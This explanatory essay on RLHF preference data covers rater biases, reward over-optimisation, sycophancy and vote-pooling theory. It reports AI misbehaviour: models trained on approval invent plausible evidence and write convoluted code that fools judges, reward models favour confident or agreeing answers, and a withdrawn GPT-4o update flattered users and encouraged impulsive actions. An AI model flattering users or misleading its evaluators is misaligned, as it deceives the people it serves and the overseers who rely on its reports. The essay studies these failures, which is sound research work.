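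Experts may also respond to the same surface qualities as everyone else. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and licensed therapists rated language models' answers above those that therapists had written. Yet the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. Their ratings of individual answers apparently didn't capture these reservations, so a reward model trained on those ratings would learn only that the therapists liked the answers.

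Credentials don't always indicate accuracy, either. In the study of drug treatment, the advanced evaluator flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. A graduate degree in biology may not help much with a question about ibuprofen, and a pharmacist may know little about a new drug.

Giving extra weight to the wrong person does more harm when the other raters are more accurate. Suppose a developer weights one of five raters as if they were right 90% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. If the other four are right 55% of the time, the supposed expert's vote always decides the verdict, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for an equal vote. If the other four are right 70% of the time, the weighted verdict is right 69% of the time and an equal vote 81%. Had the expert really been right 90% of the time, weighting would have improved on the equal vote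 by less than three points. Trusting credentials is therefore a good choice on questions where most people are close to guessing, but a poor one where ordinary raters already do fairly well.

Lay raters are the experts on some questions. A physician can judge whether an explanation is correct, but only patients can report whether they understood it. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), expert judges gave physicians' answers full marks for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave the same answers 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for emotional tone. The full marks are weak evidence of quality because the experts' scores don't vary and the physicians' answers are the study's baseline. The patients' low marks for comprehension still point to a fault that the experts' scores didn't reflect.

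Many medical studies therefore ask the two groups different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers to 30 patients' posts for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. With this design, we can't tell which group was right when they differ, but each group is asked about what it can judge, except perhaps for trustworthiness, since a layperson may trust an answer because it is confident and well written.

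*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* compared GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions about weight-loss surgery with those of two specialists. Another specialist, who didn't know where the answers came from, judged their accuracy and corrected them where necessary. Then 189 patients rated the answers for clarity, empathy and completeness. The patients preferred GPT-4o's answers 64.9% of the time and the specialists' 18.5% of the time, and those with less education preferred GPT-4o more strongly.

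The patients' judgements of clarity and empathy deserve full weight, especially after a specialist has checked the facts. Their judgements of completeness are more doubtful, because patients can't easily tell what an answer has left out. GPT-4o's answers were also more than twice as long, at 607 characters against 262, which may have made them look more complete.

A single preference label records only which answer the rater preferred overall. The rater has to weigh accuracy against clarity, and the developer can't tell which decided the choice. MultiPref partly avoids this problem by recording separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside the overall choice. A developer could give raters with a relevant degree more weight on truthfulness and count everyone equally on whether an answer was easy to use.

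## Errors that most raters share, and how training amplifies them

Asking each rater only about what they can judge doesn't help with errors that almost everyone makes, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident. Averaging doesn't remove these errors, and if they always favour the same kind of answer, the reward model learns to score that kind of answer higher.

### What more raters can't remove

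Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its true quality, plus a constant bias b that all raters share, plus an error that varies between raters. Each error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

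The term containing n shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, but the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows this for σ² = 1.

| Number of raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of raters is only as good as two independent raters. The constant bias b doesn't appear in the formula because it shifts every score equally, so averaging a million raters leaves the same bias as using one.

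Estimating ρ, the correlation between raters' errors, requires knowing the right answers, so few real estimates exist. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides enough data to calculate one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether programs written by a language model were correct, and a large set of tests determined whether they were. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the test results and 0.63 with each other. If the truth had been the only thing the verdicts had in common, their correlation with each other would have been only 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The correlation between the students' errors was therefore about (0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51. This is probably because the students mostly tried a few simple inputs, so most of them accepted programs that failed only on unusual ones. The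 group was small, and the figure may be quite different for chatbot answers.

The effect of a shared error also depends on whether it follows a pattern. When all raters misread the same ambiguous sentence, the mistake concerns one answer, and labels on other prompts can dilute it. But if they all give extra credit for a confident tone, each new label trains the reward model to make the same error.

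### How training multiplies a small bias

Suppose a confident tone adds 0.3 to an answer's reward without making the answer better. Raters would then choose the more confident of two equally good answers σ(0.3) ≈ 57% of the time, a bias that is easy to overlook in a batch of labels. In the ideal trained policy, a reward gap d multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(d/β). At β = 0.1, the odds of the confident answer over the other are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20.

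| β | Change in the odds | Confident answer's share, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | × 20 | 95% |

The bonus can also outweigh real quality. Suppose the plainer answer is better by 0.2. A policy trained at β = 0.1 would give it 88% of the time without the bias, but only 27% of the time with it, because the 0.3 bonus puts the rival answer ahead by 0.1. Collecting more labels wouldn't change either figure, because the raters' choices do imply a bonus of 0.3.

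### When the score rises and quality falls

Many biases concern qualities that are good in moderation, such as detail. Suppose an answer x hundred words long has a true value of 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words, and raters add an undeserved 2x because longer answers look more thorough.

| Length in words | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
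| 250 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

A policy whose answers start at 100 words improves until they reach 200. Further training lengthens them to 300 words, where they are no better than at the start, but the learned score rises throughout training. This is another example of reward over-optimisation, and a developer who watches only the score can't detect it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters and for true quality, and the researchers trained other reward models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. The learned score kept growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If d is that square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows the curve

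R(d) = d(a − c ln d)

where a and c depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/c − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the decline.

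More comparisons help surprisingly little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If we ignore a constant for how far comparisons carry over between prompts, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about 11%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. They advise increasing the permitted KL divergence only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

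In all of this work with gold models, the labels contain no human bias, so the decline comes from the learned reward model's mistakes. These curves can't show the effect of a bias that human raters share, because that bias would be part of the "gold" score itself. The raters' scores for a policy could keep rising after its real quality had peaked.

### Length and layout

Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) that resembles the word-count example. In it, a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange came to write longer answers of lower quality.

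*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models still have this bias. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing between the two short answers, but it usually chose the correct one when it was padded.

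Several of the newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the models penalised long answers, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. So developers can remove a known bias from the data, but they may overcorrect. In the experiments with DPO, penalising length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

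There is less evidence on layout. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise text that resembles a particular language model's style, but they didn't test headings or bullet points separately. Raters also differ in their layout preferences, as they do for length, and only their average preference is a shared bias.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked several language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of each text, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

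The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, apparently because they took hesitation for inaccuracy. The researchers had found fewer errors in the cautious texts. Hosking and colleagues suggest this is because those texts were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

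Carelessness doesn't explain this bias. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt as attention checks, and in their first experiment raters scored these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. The raters also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64. The bias remained even though the researchers had combined several people's ratings of each text, using the average score for quality and the most common verdict for errors.

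Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had the same quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

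Reward models have a similar bias. Fein and colleagues tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these scores would learn to leave out hedges, even when the uncertainty is justified.

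The bias was fairly easy to remove from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then subtracted the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The corrected models preferred plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. Similar corrections worked for length, but agreement with the user didn't correspond to any single direction.

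### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes even when that is false. Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in Anthropic's public preference data. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

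Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. Consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let q be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. The trained policy then endorses the belief with probability

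q·m₁ / (q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀)

so sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If every endorsing answer has an undeserved lead of 0.3 and β is 0.1, a model that starts out endorsing false beliefs 20% of the time ends up doing so 83% of the time. One that starts at 1% ends at 17%, so a model that is already sure of the facts is better protected.

Averages of exponentials depend heavily on extreme scores. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 99% of endorsing answers score −0.1 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 1. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 1 training lowers the endorsement rate from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.1 training raises it to 98%, almost entirely through the charming answers. A developer who tests only light optimisation (β = 1) could therefore conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

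Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the labels. They pair endorsing answers with correcting ones, take the log odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, and average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the sign of this average determines which kind of answer gets the higher mean reward. They assume unlimited data, so a shortage of labels can't explain the result. The kind of answer that wins most pairs can still get the lower mean reward. If raters chose the endorsing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs but the correction 95% of the time on the tenth, the average log odds would be −0.11, and the reward would favour correction.

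To see how common the problem is, the researchers used many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's claim and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it.

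The experiment gives stronger evidence that training amplifies the error than that the error came from raters. A reward model may favour an endorsing answer because raters did, or because it hasn't learned the fact in question. Optimisation also pushed towards the truth on most prompts.

Other results are mixed. *Locating Sycophancy* describes a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy while larger size and reasoning training reduced it, but Shapira and colleagues cite work in which larger models were more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy* attributes some of the confusion to the usual measure, which counts how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. A model may change its answer because the objection had a large effect or because the model only weakly favored its original answer, and post-training mostly affects how strongly the model favors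 that answer.

Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they didn't test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that shifts in the raters' state also cause bias, which would be correlated across labels.

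### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to prefer text that sounds like what they have read before. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model, one without preference training, assigns a higher probability. This tendency, called typicality bias, held even between answers matched for correctness.

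The formula for the trained policy shows why this narrows a model's output. Suppose the reward for an answer y includes a bonus of α times ln π₀(y), the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2. Suppose the starting policy tells four equally funny jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Training changes these to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Yet the bonus for familiarity is so small that raters would choose the most familiar joke over the least familiar one only 53% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises the exponent to 3 and the most familiar joke's share to 64%.

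This can happen even if no rater dislikes the rarer jokes, so it differs from the loss of answers that only a minority wants.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. The paper traces this to post-training for following instructions, but not specifically to raters' taste for familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* adds that supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model's output too varied rather than too narrow.

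*Verbalized Sampling* is also the name of a remedy in which the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This requires no retraining, but it doesn't change the reward model's bias.

### More convincing without being more correct

If raters can't check an answer, training may teach a model to persuade them instead of being right. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small models. In their main task, a model based on Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers compared the model before and after PPO training with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other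 on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In a second task, people had ten minutes to judge a program, and the training reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
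| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more correct. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent as much time on the trained model's output as on the original model's, so they hadn't stopped trying. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote convoluted code that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full set.

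Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused this. They found that in the published code, the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. The question-answering model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded good because they couldn't check them against the passage.

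They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, a newer Llama model with room for the full passage, and a prompt that asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model didn't improve. But accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in their rerun of the original set-up, and with the newer model it no longer did. The change of model or prompt must also have mattered, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the missing information in their summary.

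Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many training systems cut off long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some rating jobs, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice without mentioning either restriction.

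Nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the corrected models. The original result shows that people approve more wrong answers after training in which neither the model nor the reward could check the facts. It doesn't show how often normal RLHF has this effect, and it provides little evidence about averaging, since the reward for programs involved no human ratings. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

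### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

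OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

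ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so random errors in their ratings would largely have cancelled out, leaving the preferences that users tended to share. The person giving the thumbs-up had usually also written the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation.

The tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. This trial used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it missed sycophancy for much the same reason as the new training signal.

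Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. A few people who had spent a long time with the model had noticed something that didn't show up in an average over many more people.

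OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, let some users try models early, and offer a choice of personalities.

The episode is good evidence that a large volume of ratings doesn't protect against a shared bias. It is weaker evidence about hired raters, who judge other people's conversations by following written instructions. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also didn't say what the primary reward signal consisted of.

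### What a single careful rater would also get wrong

Much of this would happen without merging. Over-optimisation occurs even when a single gold model supplies every label. A single rater who likes familiar phrasing passes that preference on just as a crowd does, and rating more carefully doesn't help because there is no fact to check. Merging may even reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user, because someone who judges answers to their own questions rewards their own misconceptions, while a group corrects those that most of its members don't share.

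A rater who looks up the facts, however, can avoid choosing answers that are confident but wrong. Suppose one rater in five does this and picks the accurate answer over a confident wrong one 95% of the time. The other four go by tone and pick the accurate answer 35% of the time. The table shows how often a policy trained at β = 0.1 would give the accurate answer if it started out giving each answer half the time.

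| Source of the labels | Labels for the accurate answer | Score gap | Policy gives the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater who checks | 95% | 2.94 | over 99.9% |
| One of the other four | 35% | −0.62 | 0.2% |
| All five, pooled | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| Majority vote of all five | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

As in the pharmacist example, the other four raters outweigh the one who knows better, but the pooled labels do less harm than labels from any one of the four would have done. Whether pooling made the result worse therefore depends on who the developer would have hired instead.

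Majority voting makes a shared bias worse than single raters' labels would, because it enlarges undeserved leads as well as deserved ones. If raters choose independently, a majority vote of three turns a lead of 0.3 into 0.45, and a vote of nine turns it into 0.74. At β = 0.1, the favoured style then becomes about 90 times likelier relative to an equally good rival with three raters and 1,700 times likelier with nine, compared with 20 times with one. A developer can offset some of this with a larger β, but adding raters to the vote without raising β makes the bias worse.

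Comparing a sample of labels with carefully checked facts, as Hosking and colleagues did, can reveal a shared bias that agreement rates can't. Researchers can also test for one by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in tone or length, since an unbiased group would choose each version about half the time.

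## When raters want different things: which answers the pooled score favours

Two careful raters who know the same facts can still prefer different answers because they want different things from a chatbot. Neither rater's label is a mistake, so a majority vote has no correct label to recover. A reward model trained on the pooled labels still learns to rank the answers, and its ranking can favour answers that serve users worse on average.

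### What the labels leave out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The instructions can also be hidden context, if some raters had to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose users value the two kinds of answer as follows.

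| Users | Share | Value of other content | Value of aid information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Low income | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Aid information has the higher average value. But if every user picks the answer they value more, aid information loses 80 to 20, and the reward model scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 below the other content. The labels don't record that the well-off users would lose only 0.1 by reading about the grant, while the low-income users lose 0.8 by not reading about it.

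Oddly, the ranking improves when users choose less reliably. Suppose each user chooses according to their own values, following the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness s, where a lower s means less reliable choices.

| Choice sharpness s | Labels for aid information | Its score minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | +0.07 |
| 5 | 49.8% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| No random choices | 20% | −1.39 |

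At low sharpness, the well-off users choose almost at random because they hardly care, while the low-income users still clearly favour the grant. The vote shares therefore reflect how strongly each group cares. Barnett and colleagues' unreliable teachers were informative for the same reason. When s is above about 4.9, the well-off users pick the other content often enough to outvote everyone else.

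Pooling can still work when people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled score ranks answers by average value if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. Random error fits these conditions reasonably well, but the grant doesn't. Its value varies more between users than the value of the other content, and both depend on the same hidden fact about the user.

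No algorithm can recover an answer's average value from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the users value answer B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, even though B is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

Numerical ratings would distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by ordinary regression on each user's values learns the average of those values. For this to work in practice, a 4 from one rater has to mean the same as a 4 from another, and some raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data didn't use the scale consistently across their own ratings.

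### The pooled score as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the pooled Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random.

The proof extends the calculation for a single pair, where the loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins equals the actual share. With several answers, the slope of the loss with respect to one answer's score is its total predicted wins minus its total actual wins. The best scores therefore satisfy, for every answer A,

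Σ σ(r(A) − r(c)) = Σ P(A beats c), summed over every other answer c

The right-hand side is A's Borda count, apart from a constant factor. On the left, an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins than one with a lower score. So the answer with more actual wins must also have the higher score. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, so that a best set of scores always exists.)

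Now suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows each answer's share of wins if nobody makes random choices.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the higher Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model scores B 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for all three answers and trains at β = 0.1 would produce B about 95% of the time. If no rater had compared C with A or B, the policy would produce A 98% of the time.

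Choosing B is a sensible compromise if A's supporters would be nearly as happy with it, since everyone ranks B first or second while 40% of raters rank A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which it isn't. 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A's average value is 6, more than twice B's 2.8, and A wins both its comparisons 60 to 40. But B beats C 90 to 10, so it averages 1.3 wins per rater to A's 1.2.

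The Borda count gives the wrong result here because it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. Someone who values an answer a hundred times more than the next one therefore ranks it only one place higher.

Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of Borda counts. In the example with 60% and 40% of raters, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a third of them did, B would win less than 80% of its comparisons with C and its total would fall below 1.2, so A would have the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't test whether raters do this. A paid rater who sees a few random pairs would find it difficult, but an organised group rating a public chatbot's answers might manage it.

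### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of values for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, much like the reward model that Zhang and colleagues later used to detect split votes. If raters prefer A to B, the loss is

−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

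where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is 1 above B's, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The other version predicts the probability of each of ten possible values.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. At first, the models could predict from the prompt which standard the raters had used. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one.

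They then looked at 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer. Accuracy is the share of helpfulness labels the model predicted correctly on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy |
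|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the results slightly worse until the researchers scored each answer cautiously, at the 1st percentile of its predicted values, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores −1.33, below a safer answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores −0.20. The harmful answers tended to have a large spread because they were helpful by one standard and bad by the other.

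The researchers also used the models to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. They divided the variation in mean scores between answers by the total variation, which includes the predicted spread within each answer. A lower ratio, r², indicates more hidden context. For the mean-and-spread model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture.

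The researchers measured these results on reward models and didn't train a policy with them. The conflict was also partly artificial, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels only 63% of the time when it judged by the same standard. A developer who records which question each rater answered can train separate models instead of using the method. The method is more useful when raters interpret the same instructions differently without anyone noticing.

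A cautious score also penalises anything controversial, including a joke that half the users love. In the student example it would happen to favour the grant, because nobody values aid information below 0.4. But calculating the score requires those values, which can't be inferred from an 80–20 split.

### How much average value can be lost

In the student example, users get an average value of 0.42 when they could have had 0.50. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the best average value users could have had divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. In the student example, the ratio is 0.50/0.42, or 1.19.

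Some loss is unavoidable even when all users assign every answer a value between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness s. Suppose s is 4.6, so a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose also that about 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1.

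The minority picks the special answer 99% of the time. The majority hardly cares and picks it 39% of the time. Overall it wins

0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 0.39 ≈ 50%

of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so the special one looks exactly like the rest however many labels the developer collects. Yet its average value is 0.19, and theirs is 0.08. With many answers to choose from, a method that can only guess will almost always miss it.

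Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For large s this is about s/2. A method that tracks which labels came from the same person might do better, because the special answer's supporters reject every other answer.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, it eventually always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, and at least about s when s is large.

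| Choice sharpness s | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The results are much worse when training has to keep the policy close to its starting point. Suppose s is 10, and 999 in 1,000 users value an excellent answer at 1, a passable one at 0.1 and an eccentric one at 0. The remaining user values only the eccentric answer, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve the excellent answer. The passable answer beats it 0.06% of the time and the eccentric one 0.10% of the time, mainly because of that one user, so the eccentric answer gets a higher score than the passable one.

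This does no harm if the policy can learn to give the excellent answer. But if the starting policy almost never writes it, and the KL limit prevents a large change, only the other two answers are realistic options. Training then favours the eccentric answer, which is worth 0.001 on average, over the passable one, which is worth 0.1. With examples like this, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. If the answers in a pair aren't drawn independently of each other, the distortion has no upper limit, whatever s is.

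### Nash learning

Developers can rank answers by voting rules other than Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that data on how often each answer wins in each pair are also enough to apply such rules, for example choosing the answer that beats the most other answers by majority vote.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues compare with RLHF, learns how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer its own score. It then looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same KL limit. Such a policy, called a Nash equilibrium strategy, always exists because competition between two policies is a symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

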